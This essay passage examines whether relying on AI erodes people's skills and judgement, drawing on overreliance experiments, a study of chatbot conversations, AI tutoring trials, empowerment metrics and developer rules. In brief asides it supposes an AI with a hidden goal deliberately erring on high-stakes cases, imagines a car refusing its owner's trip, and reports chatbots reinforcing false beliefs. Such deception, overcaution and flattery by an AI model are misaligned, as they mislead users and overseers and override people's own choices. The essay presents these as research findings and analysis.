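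The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gave the best-known account of a society losing skills in "Demography and Cultural Evolution" (2004). Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the island's older deposits but not in those from roughly the last 3,000 years. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians also lacked several things mainlanders had, such as boomerangs and fitted winter clothing.

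Henrich explained this without assuming that anyone became less intelligent or stopped trying. Learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person through luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these few. In his model, average skill changes each generation by −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*), where *a* is how far a typical copy falls short, *b* is how much copies vary and *N* is the number of learners. If *a* is eight times *b*, a community needs about 1,700 learners to maintain the skill. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people in all, so a difficult craft could have had too few learners to maintain it.

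Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost much that they needed. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that their tools suited the island, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environment than on population. Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2016 and concluded that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity. The Tasmanian case is therefore more useful as an illustration of how a society could lose knowledge than as proof that one did. The population that matters in Henrich's model is the number of people learning a particular skill, which can be tiny even in a world of eight billion.

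The loss of Fogbank is much better documented. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads around 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It built a new plant and followed the old method as well as it could, but the product didn't work properly. Investigators eventually discovered that Fogbank needed an impurity that had been in the original ingredients but was removed by modern purification. The original workers hadn't known this, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out.

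The government was producing Fogbank again by 2008, after a delay of at least a year and about $69 million spent on the problem. That effort is tiny compared with Russell's trillion person-years of learning, and it suggests that a society can recover a single lost skill fairly cheaply. But the government badly wanted this skill back, and it could hire chemists who had trained in a thriving field. If chemistry itself had died out, the government would first have had to find people willing to spend years learning it and someone able to teach them.

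## Whether people hand over their judgement too

The US government forgot how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, but it still decided for itself to refurbish the warheads. People who rely on AI might stop choosing their own aims as well as losing skills.

Suppose a woman tells an AI system that she wants to retire at 62 and won't invest in arms companies, and then lets it pick her shares. She has handed over a task. If she instead asks it when she should retire and whether arms companies are so bad, and accepts whatever it answers, she is also letting it decide what she should aim for.

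Someone who lets an AI system manage her investments could also end up letting it decide what she wants from them. Her instructions don't cover everything, so the system has to guess, for instance, how much risk she would take in order to leave more to her children. If she never looks at the accounts, she may not notice that there was a choice to make. She may also assume that a system this good at choosing shares knows what is best for the rest of her life, although being good at reaching a goal is different from knowing which goal someone should have. But she could equally spend the time she saves thinking harder about what the money is for.

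### Krook's argument

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that once AI makes better decisions than people, it will stop making sense for people to decide. The argument has four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will surpass people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will leave more and more decisions to AI, until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
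4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will prefer them and resist human decision-making.

Krook expects this even if AI is perfectly aligned, and compares it to a conservatorship. In a conservatorship, a court finds someone incapable of managing their own affairs and gives a guardian power over their money, property and life choices. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in control, although she was well enough to tour. Krook thinks AI could become humanity's guardian, for people's own good.

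Krook also considers self-driving cars, which supporters of handing decisions to AI cite as evidence. Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. In response, Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining and the roads are dangerous. The car's assessment of the roads may be correct, but whether the party is worth the risk depends on how much the owner cares about the friend.

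The same example shows a weakness in the third assumption. A machine's superior driving gives people a reason to let it drive, but not to let it choose where they go. The third assumption also fits badly with the first. If nothing can make up for losing autonomy, people who keep deciding for themselves and get worse results aren't being illogical, because they have kept what matters most. So Krook's argument works only if people ignore autonomy when they weigh up whether to let the machine decide. They might well do so, since Krook points out that people are often too tired, lazy or overwhelmed to decide. But this makes the argument more a prediction about how people will behave, which evidence can test, than a proof that they would be foolish to behave otherwise.

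The comparison with conservatorship is also less worrying than it seems. Courts appoint a guardian only when a person is incapable of making their own decisions, and only as a last resort. It isn't enough that someone else would choose better, as an accountant might with a person's savings. So better AI wouldn't justify guardianship unless people also became incapable. Krook expects people to lose their skills, but the evidence for lasting loss is mixed.

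### When overruling a machine makes things worse

Krook's tipping point is most plausible where there is a right answer. Suppose an AI system decides 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 95 right. A person reviews the decisions and overrules 10 of them. Two of those overrides correct an error, and the other eight replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the number of right decisions falls from 95 to 89. With only two options, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review improves accuracy only if more than half the overrides are right.

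This standard is hard to meet. The reviewer in the example is quite perceptive, overruling 40% of the errors (2 of 5) and only about 8% of the right answers (8 of 95), which is almost five times the rate for errors as for right answers. But right answers outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so the rate for errors would have to be 19 times as high for the reviewer to overrule as many errors as right answers. If the system were right 99% of the time, it would have to be 99 times as high.

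In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. People overruled the system in 30.5% of cases. They were right to do so in 9.7% of all cases and wrong in 20.8%, so their accuracy was about 64%, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always agreeing.

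Mishra and colleagues also showed some people what the system concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions matched, people followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that matching conclusions were no more reliable than conflicting ones. When the two conflicted, people behaved much as before. The extra information did not help people find the system's mistakes.

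There are still good reasons to let people overrule a machine that is usually right. Some errors do more harm than others, and correcting two that would have sent innocent people to prison outweighs spoiling eight decisions about parking fines. The 95% figure also describes past cases. If the world changed and the system's accuracy fell to 60%, the same reviewer, overruling errors and right answers at the same rates, would correct 16 and spoil about 5, raising accuracy to 71%. At these rates, the reviewer raises accuracy whenever the system's own accuracy is below about 83%. A system with a hidden goal could also deliberately get the five cases that mattered wrong while deciding 95 ordinary ones correctly.

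People who lose a case may also want somebody to be accountable for the decision and to hear an appeal. Most of these reasons support keeping the power to overrule a machine but using it rarely.

The calculation also assumes an agreed right answer, and choices such as whether to have a carbon tax don't have one. High accuracy can therefore justify letting a machine perform tasks, but not letting it choose the aims.

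### Following wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice from AI and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. The people judging used cars often made both mistakes. In other recent experiments, over-reliance was the bigger problem.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In their first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give a confident wrong answer about half the time. People consulted it on just over half the problems, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong.

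Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny. In a later study of 450 people, they paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every problem whether their answer was right. The table compares how often participants in these experiments rejected wrong and right advice.

| Experiment | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Ratio |
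|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | 39% | 28% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning problems, first study (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 7% | 2.8 |
| Reasoning problems, later study, no pay or feedback | 20% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Reasoning problems, later study, pay and feedback | 42% | 8% | 5.4 |

Pay and feedback made people much better at telling good advice from bad. This means the participants still had their judgement, but many didn't use it until they had a reason to. Even so, a ratio of 5.4 is far below the 19 needed to improve on a system that was right 95% of the time.

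The people who followed wrong advice may have been acting reasonably. Chatbots usually get puzzles like these right, and nobody had warned the participants that this one would often be wrong. Even though the chatbot had been sabotaged, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems on average, slightly more than those without it. Their confidence is more worrying. They rated it at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, and it didn't fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers.

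Judgement also includes knowing when not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question.

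In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for AI advice. In another, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI advice was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues then offered people ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Those with access to AI asked for slightly less advice and declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. People who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41% of the time.

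Asking the AI was sensible, because participants couldn't have known how bad it was at these questions, and newer models often answered most of them correctly. But participants also almost stopped considering "I don't know" as an answer, even when a wrong guess cost them money, which looks more like surrendering their judgement. Still, the questions were film trivia for ten cents each, and people would presumably be more careful when deciding whether to have surgery.

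Expertise seems to help people only a little in resisting wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions about tutoring, tutors made mistakes in 66% of the cases where the AI had given a wrong label, and members of the public in 76%. Both groups made fewer mistakes on the same questions without AI suggestions.

These experiments used questions with right answers, whereas a 2025 trial in Britain looked at personal advice. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and about three quarters later reported following its advice. This doesn't show that they handed over their judgement, because people also follow advice from friends, and someone who takes a suggestion to exercise more may already have wanted to. To tell whether people are giving up their own aims, researchers need to look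 at what people ask AI for.

### What people ask chatbots to decide

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of chatbot conversations, studied this on a large scale. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead her about what lives in the forest, or pressure her into giving it less weight than her own values would. It could also draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

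Losing a skill doesn't count by itself under this definition, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off. Deferring to someone else doesn't automatically count either, so the study is more relevant to judgement than to competence.

The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Because the researchers usually couldn't tell what a user's values were, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation counted if someone asked the chatbot to make a moral judgement for them, even if they later ignored the answer.

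Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of people handing over value judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each appeared in at least one in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs.

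Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In the conversations that raised concerns about value judgements, nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulative, and they rarely argued with the answer.

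People ask their friends whether they are in the wrong, so asking a chatbot the same thing doesn't mean handing over their judgement. The clearest signs that people had handed it over came from a small group who consulted the chatbot before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Some users also sent partners or relatives messages the chatbot had written, then immediately regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers found evidence of people acting against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and adopting false beliefs in 0.048%.

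In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would learn about harm that users noticed, but it would also reward the chatbot for some harm that they missed.

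*Who's in Charge?* looked at single conversations, so it couldn't show what people did afterwards or whether they asked for more help the following month. It missed anyone who regretted taking the chatbot's advice but never came back to complain. It covered only Claude, whose users may differ from other people. The AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, though the company had no obvious interest in finding that its customers prefer conversations that may harm them.

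### Whether people would let AI govern

The heads of AI companies who argued in November 2026 about handing over control all said in public that people should stay in charge. Voters have sometimes been less sure. When IE University in Spain surveyed eight European countries in 2019, 25% of respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, though views varied by country, with 66% of Spaniards in favour and 69% of Britons against. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against.

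The two questions were different, so the results don't show that support doubled in two years. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, when few people had used such a system. The answers are better evidence of frustration with politicians than of willingness to obey a machine. People who dislike politicians can easily support replacing them with an algorithm in a survey, because nobody is going to do it. When Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions, he won about 3% of the vote.

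### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella to his cabinet. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella would mainly manage and award all public contracts, making the process "100% free of corruption". Taken literally, this would have transferred considerable power to an AI system.

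The detailed plan was more modest. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes four tasks: helping to draft contract terms, setting out who may bid, proposing price limits and checking that bidders' documents are complete. A human expert would review the results at every stage. Rama said that the government wasn't giving Diella responsibility for governing or making final decisions, as Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports.

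Even that plan has hardly begun. Diella started as an assistant that helped people find public services on the government's website. In February, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. About a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been drafted, according to El País's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Rama has since announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

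There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. Its speech to parliament was a recorded video. Prosecutors are investigating whether senior officials at the agency that built Diella rigged tenders, though El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do so.

The case is poor evidence that people are surrendering their judgement to AI, but it shows how a machine can blur who is responsible. The government never named a person legally answerable for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. A critic told DW that an algorithm cannot answer to citizens as a minister does. If Diella began to recommend winners, officials could blame the software for choices they had made themselves.

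From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find people guilty of benefit fraud, often without any official checking. A state review later found that 93% of about 22,000 fully automated findings were wrong. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was much simpler than today's AI, but the agency let it make decisions that ruined some people financially. The state was able to take back the power to make those decisions, and did so after about two years.

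### Whether deference is growing

The experiments each took a single session, so they can't show whether people defer more as they get used to AI. The best evidence of change comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise.

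The rise doesn't show that individual users were giving up more of their judgement. Different people may have started leaving ratings. As the chatbot improved, fewer people would have had basic mistakes to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those that were rated. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. The researchers couldn't separate these causes, and they don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

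Changes within a single conversation were easier to see. When a chatbot encouraged false beliefs, the problem usually got worse over the conversation as users built on each confirmation. People who asked for moral verdicts or instructions mostly kept asking at about the same rate.

People may defer to AI more as it improves. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people became more careful when they were paid and could see their mistakes. Users of better AI will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to check. Much of that extra trust would be reasonable where the answers are more reliable. It would be a problem if people extended it to questions about what they should want, where no one can tell them afterwards that the answer was wrong.

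No study has yet shown people going from delegating work to handing over their judgement. The low rates in conversations about software suggest that people can delegate a great deal of technical work without asking AI how to live. But the same person might ask Claude to fix a program in one conversation and to decide whether to end a marriage in another, and *Who's in Charge?* would have treated the two as unrelated.

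## Designing AI that keeps people capable

Developers have a good deal of influence over how people rely on AI, because they decide whether an assistant answers at once, asks a question first or shows the user how to do the task. Several companies and research groups have tried to design AI that keeps people capable, but they all face a difficulty that Russell described in *Human Compatible*, which is that people may prefer a machine that does everything. Users can usually find such a machine, so a design that keeps them capable also has to appeal to them enough that they keep using it.

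### A tutor that gives hints

The best-known trial of an AI assistant that withholds answers took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). Nearly a thousand students each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar ones. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

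| What students had while practising | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the classes that had only books, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam, though the data would fit anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain. The tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but there is no sign that students learned more with it than with only books.

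Hints may be only part of the reason the tutor worked better than the ordinary chatbot. The tutor's instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot had to solve the problems itself and got only 51% of them right. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines whether these mistakes explain the exam results. Students did not do clearly worse on problems where the chatbot's reasoning was often wrong, though its arithmetic errors may have done some harm. The researchers think the main problem was that students relied on the chatbot instead of working out the problems themselves. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" A trial could better isolate the effect of hints by giving both assistants the solutions and allowing only one to reveal them.

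Students misjudged how the assistants had affected their learning. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although they hadn't. Students couldn't choose their assistant, and two staff members in each room made sure nobody opened another website. The trial therefore didn't test the situation that worries Russell, in which a student can close the tutor and open an assistant that gives answers more readily.

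### Whether people choose to be taught

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 132 programming students could use other chatbots besides the assistant they were given. For 30 of them, that assistant knew which problem they were working on but answered with guiding questions. Seven of those 30 (23%) also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% of the students with other kinds of assistant, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that students can often get past guiding questions without switching chatbots, by rephrasing a request or asking more bluntly. Sometimes they have a good reason, since a student who has been stuck for hours may need the answer.

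Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American nonprofit Khan Academy, also withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy's exercises in their daily remedial maths sessions, and students could open Khanmigo with one click. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This small gain is about what earlier research would predict from the exercises without the AI.

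The likely explanation is that students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the median student consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The education news site Chalkbeat reported that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer. Use is lower still when nobody sets aside time for it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that about 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo.

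The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn’t Mean They’ll Use Them* describes similar behavior among younger children in two trials of an AI reading tutor. Their schools expected at least two half-hour sessions a week, but average use was just over two minutes a week in one district and just over five in the other.

Estonia has tried this nationally, with an app for upper secondary students that it developed with OpenAI. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the app opened to roughly 20,000 students in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, less than a fifth of all the students. Before the programme, 64% to 90% of Estonian students already used commercial tools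 such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, says in ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential* that students see a lot of promise in the app but find it "really annoying".

People don't always choose a tool they like. Physics students in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026) rated an AI-supported worked example well after using it, but seldom picked it when given a choice. An ordinary worked example showed them the whole solution straight away.

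Much less is known about adults and students working on their own. In 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides users with questions and checks their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Those who had study mode scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam than those who used Google and YouTube, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT.

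People use ChatGPT to learn. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) counts up to 70 million conversations a week in which people test what they know. It also counts more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the busiest times of the school year. The figures count different things, and neither measures how many people turn on study mode.

Help that appears without being asked for may work better. In a companion experiment in the same Tennessee district, a chatbot popped up automatically and students could move on only after answering correctly. They worked more slowly but more accurately, and a week later they did better without AI, although Oreopoulos and Low call that effect small and imprecise. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo along similar lines. So a school can partly overcome Russell's difficulty by deciding what is on students'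 screens, but adults at home decide that for themselves.

### Rewarding AI for the options people have

A tutor knows what its student is supposed to learn, but a general assistant often doesn't know what its user wants. In an assistance game, it has to infer this from the user's behaviour. Some researchers have tried to avoid this inference by rewarding the assistant for leaving people able to do many different things, whatever they turn out to want.

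The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later situation:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′), over all choices of *p*(*a*).

Here *A* is the agent's action or sequence of actions, *S*′ is the state that follows, and *p*(*a*) is how often the agent picks each action. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*′) measures, in bits, how much an observer could learn about the action from seeing only the later state. A prisoner whose cell stays the same whatever he does has an empowerment of zero. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. Four buttons that open four different doors give 2 bits, but if two of the buttons open the same door, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about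 1.6 bits.

In "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues turned this measure into a method of helping people. Their assistant earns a reward for increasing a person's empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly is too slow for complicated tasks, so they also used a shortcut that simulates random actions and checks how widely the results spread out. They tested the method in small grid worlds and in a computer game in which the assistant helped people land a spacecraft. Their assistant doesn't need a list of possible goals, whereas one that guesses a person's goal from a list can go badly wrong if the real goal isn't on it.

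Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in "Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans" (2025). Their programming assistant writes the code it can easily predict and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. It is encouraging that people liked an assistant that did less, but the study didn't test whether they became better programmers. The predictable parts are often the ones a beginner most needs to practise. A more capable model would also find more of the code predictable, so it would leave less for the programmer to do.

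Testing people only while they use an AI assistant can miss enfeeblement. Suppose a woman can find her way to four parts of a city alone, and to eight with a navigation assistant. After ten years of following directions, she can find only two alone, but a test with the assistant could still show eight.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 places (2 bits) | 8 places (3 bits) |
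| Ten years later | 2 places (1 bit) | 8 places (3 bits) |

An assistant that counts only the options she has with its help will record 3 bits throughout, so it won't detect the loss. To detect it, the assistant would have to estimate what she could do without its help, or occasionally let her try alone.

Designers would then have to decide how much her unaided ability matters. Suppose the assistant could teach her the roads as they travelled. She would stay at 2 bits alone, but the lessons take time, so her options with the assistant would fall to 2.5 bits. If the designers weight the two figures by how often the assistant is likely to be out of action, teaching her is worthwhile only if it will be unavailable more than a third of the time. An assistant more reliable than that would let her forget the roads. The designers could give her own ability extra weight because competence is valuable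 in itself, but that is a judgement about how people should live, which can't be derived from the formula.

Empowerment is also a poor measure of the will to use one's options. If the woman could ask for any of the eight places but always goes where the assistant suggests, she still scores 3 bits. Many of the best choices people make also reduce their options. Having a child or spending ten years training as a surgeon rules out many other futures, so a machine that gave empowerment too much weight might try to talk people out of doing either.

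Russell's difficulty leaves designers with a trade-off. If an assistant measures people's options by what they can do with its help, it will rarely annoy them, but it won't detect a decline in their own skills. Protecting what people can do without help means sometimes leaving them to work things out themselves, and they may respond by replacing the assistant.

### Whose options count

An AI assistant that gives one person more options can leave another with fewer. If two sisters share a car, an assistant that always keeps it ready for one leaves the other without it. In "When Empowerment Disempowers" (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues showed in simulated grid worlds that an assistant maximising one person's empowerment can greatly reduce another's influence and rewards. An assistant that counted both people's empowerment did less damage but benefited its own user less.

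Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham offer a more elaborate measure in "Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power" (2025). Their method estimates how likely each person would be to achieve each of a wide range of possible goals, given the person's limited rationality and how the machine will behave. It then raises each probability to a power greater than one and adds up the results, so that being sure of reaching one goal counts for more than having an even chance at two. With a power of 2, for example, the certain goal is worth 1 and the two uncertain ones are worth 0.5 together.

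The method then combines everyone's scores in a way that favours those with the least power. In one simple version, the machine tries to minimise the sum of 1/*X*, where *X* is each person's score. Suppose it can either give Ana 16 achievable goals and Ben 2, or give them 4 each. Adding up bits would favour the unequal split, by 5 bits to 4. Heitzig and Potham's rule favours the equal one, because 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 is less than 1/16 + 1/2 ≈ 0.56. The machine is also meant to maximise the measure only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one, in case the measure is wrong.

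This approach is a serious attempt at a problem that single-user assistants ignore, but so far it has been illustrated only in simple simulations. It also builds in contested moral views, such as how much inequality is acceptable and which goals to include, for example whether to count a burglar's ability to enter other people's houses. Because people's scores depend on how the machine will behave, they could stay high while people's own skills declined, unless the calculation allowed for the machine breaking down or no longer helping.

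Customers might not want such an AI anyway. Ana would probably prefer an assistant that worked only for her. A company or government that could afford a powerful AI would have even less reason to choose one that weighed everybody else's options against the buyer's.

### What developers tell their models

Companies also give their models written instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just write it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve. The constitution also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to make decisions about their own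 lives. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has included a section on real-world ties since October 2025. The section tells ChatGPT to support people's connections with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The Model Spec also states that humanity should stay in control of how people use AI, and that OpenAI won't allow others to use its models to undermine human autonomy. In August 2025, OpenAI said separately that if someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer.

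Anthropic's test resembles the distinction between momentary and considered preferences, and it avoids most of the charge of paternalism because people's own wishes decide the matter. But it does little for someone who never mentions wanting to learn. It also applies to one person at a time. A thousand programmers might each be right, on reflection, to let Claude write their code, and their profession could still end up with too few people who understand that code. Neither company's rules require a model to refuse work to preserve a skill that society needs, and few users would welcome such a rule.

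### Testing how models behave

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's ability to shape their own future. One AI model wrote 500 test messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another scored the tested models' replies by deducting points for specific faults. For instance, a reply that gave a learner the full answer lost 7 points out of 10.

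| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement unprompted | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without revealing the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33% |
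| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |

The learning result is worse than it looks, because the imaginary users had asked the model not to give them the answer. Typical replies worked through the problem step by step and then gave the answer anyway. So these models often failed even in what should be the easy case, when the user wants to learn.

The test on important decisions is closer to Russell's case. Users asked the model to make a choice for them, such as whether to quit a job. They said they would act on the reply and gave reasons, such as stress, why the model should decide. Anthropic's models scored 60% on average and xAI's 18%. OpenAI's ranged from 49% for o3 to under 4% for GPT-4.1. A typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended a choice.

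More capable models didn't always do better. The newest models in the study asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones. But Anthropic's Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24% on social boundaries, where its Claude 3.5 models had scored about 90% or more. Since the older models scored so well, the newer ones can't have scored low for lack of ability.

The six behaviours can also conflict. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values, for example when a user cared more about palindromes than about money. A model that readily questions people's choices for their own good may also question choices that are merely unusual.

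Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target. Each test was a single exchange in English, so it couldn't detect dependence building up over months. People also disagree about what helps. The 468 people who rated some of the replies agreed with one another less than the AI judge agreed with their average. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show whether Anthropic's 2026 constitution made a difference.

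Training can work against the written rules. Companies often use a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would like better, to reward an assistant during training. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes scored a reply higher than the alternative even though it had more potential to disempower the user. If customers' approval shapes an assistant, and they like having it decide for them, that preference can affect its behaviour before any of them switch to a rival.

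Good behaviour may also be easy to turn off. HumaneBench, a set of tests that the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, measures whether chatbots protect users' wellbeing, including their independence. Most of the models tested began to act against users' interests when given a simple instruction to disregard wellbeing. Whoever writes an app's instructions to the model can therefore undo much of what the model's developer intended.

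### AI that answers questions but does not act

A more radical proposal is to build AI that has no goals of its own and takes no actions. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call such a system "Scientist AI". One part of the system would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Later in 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

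Scientist AI is meant to reflect uncertainty in the evidence. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a new pesticide is to seriously harm bees. One theory is 80% likely to be right and gives a 1% chance of serious harm, while a rival theory is 20% likely to be right and gives a 30% chance. Scientist AI should weight each theory by its probability and answer 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%.

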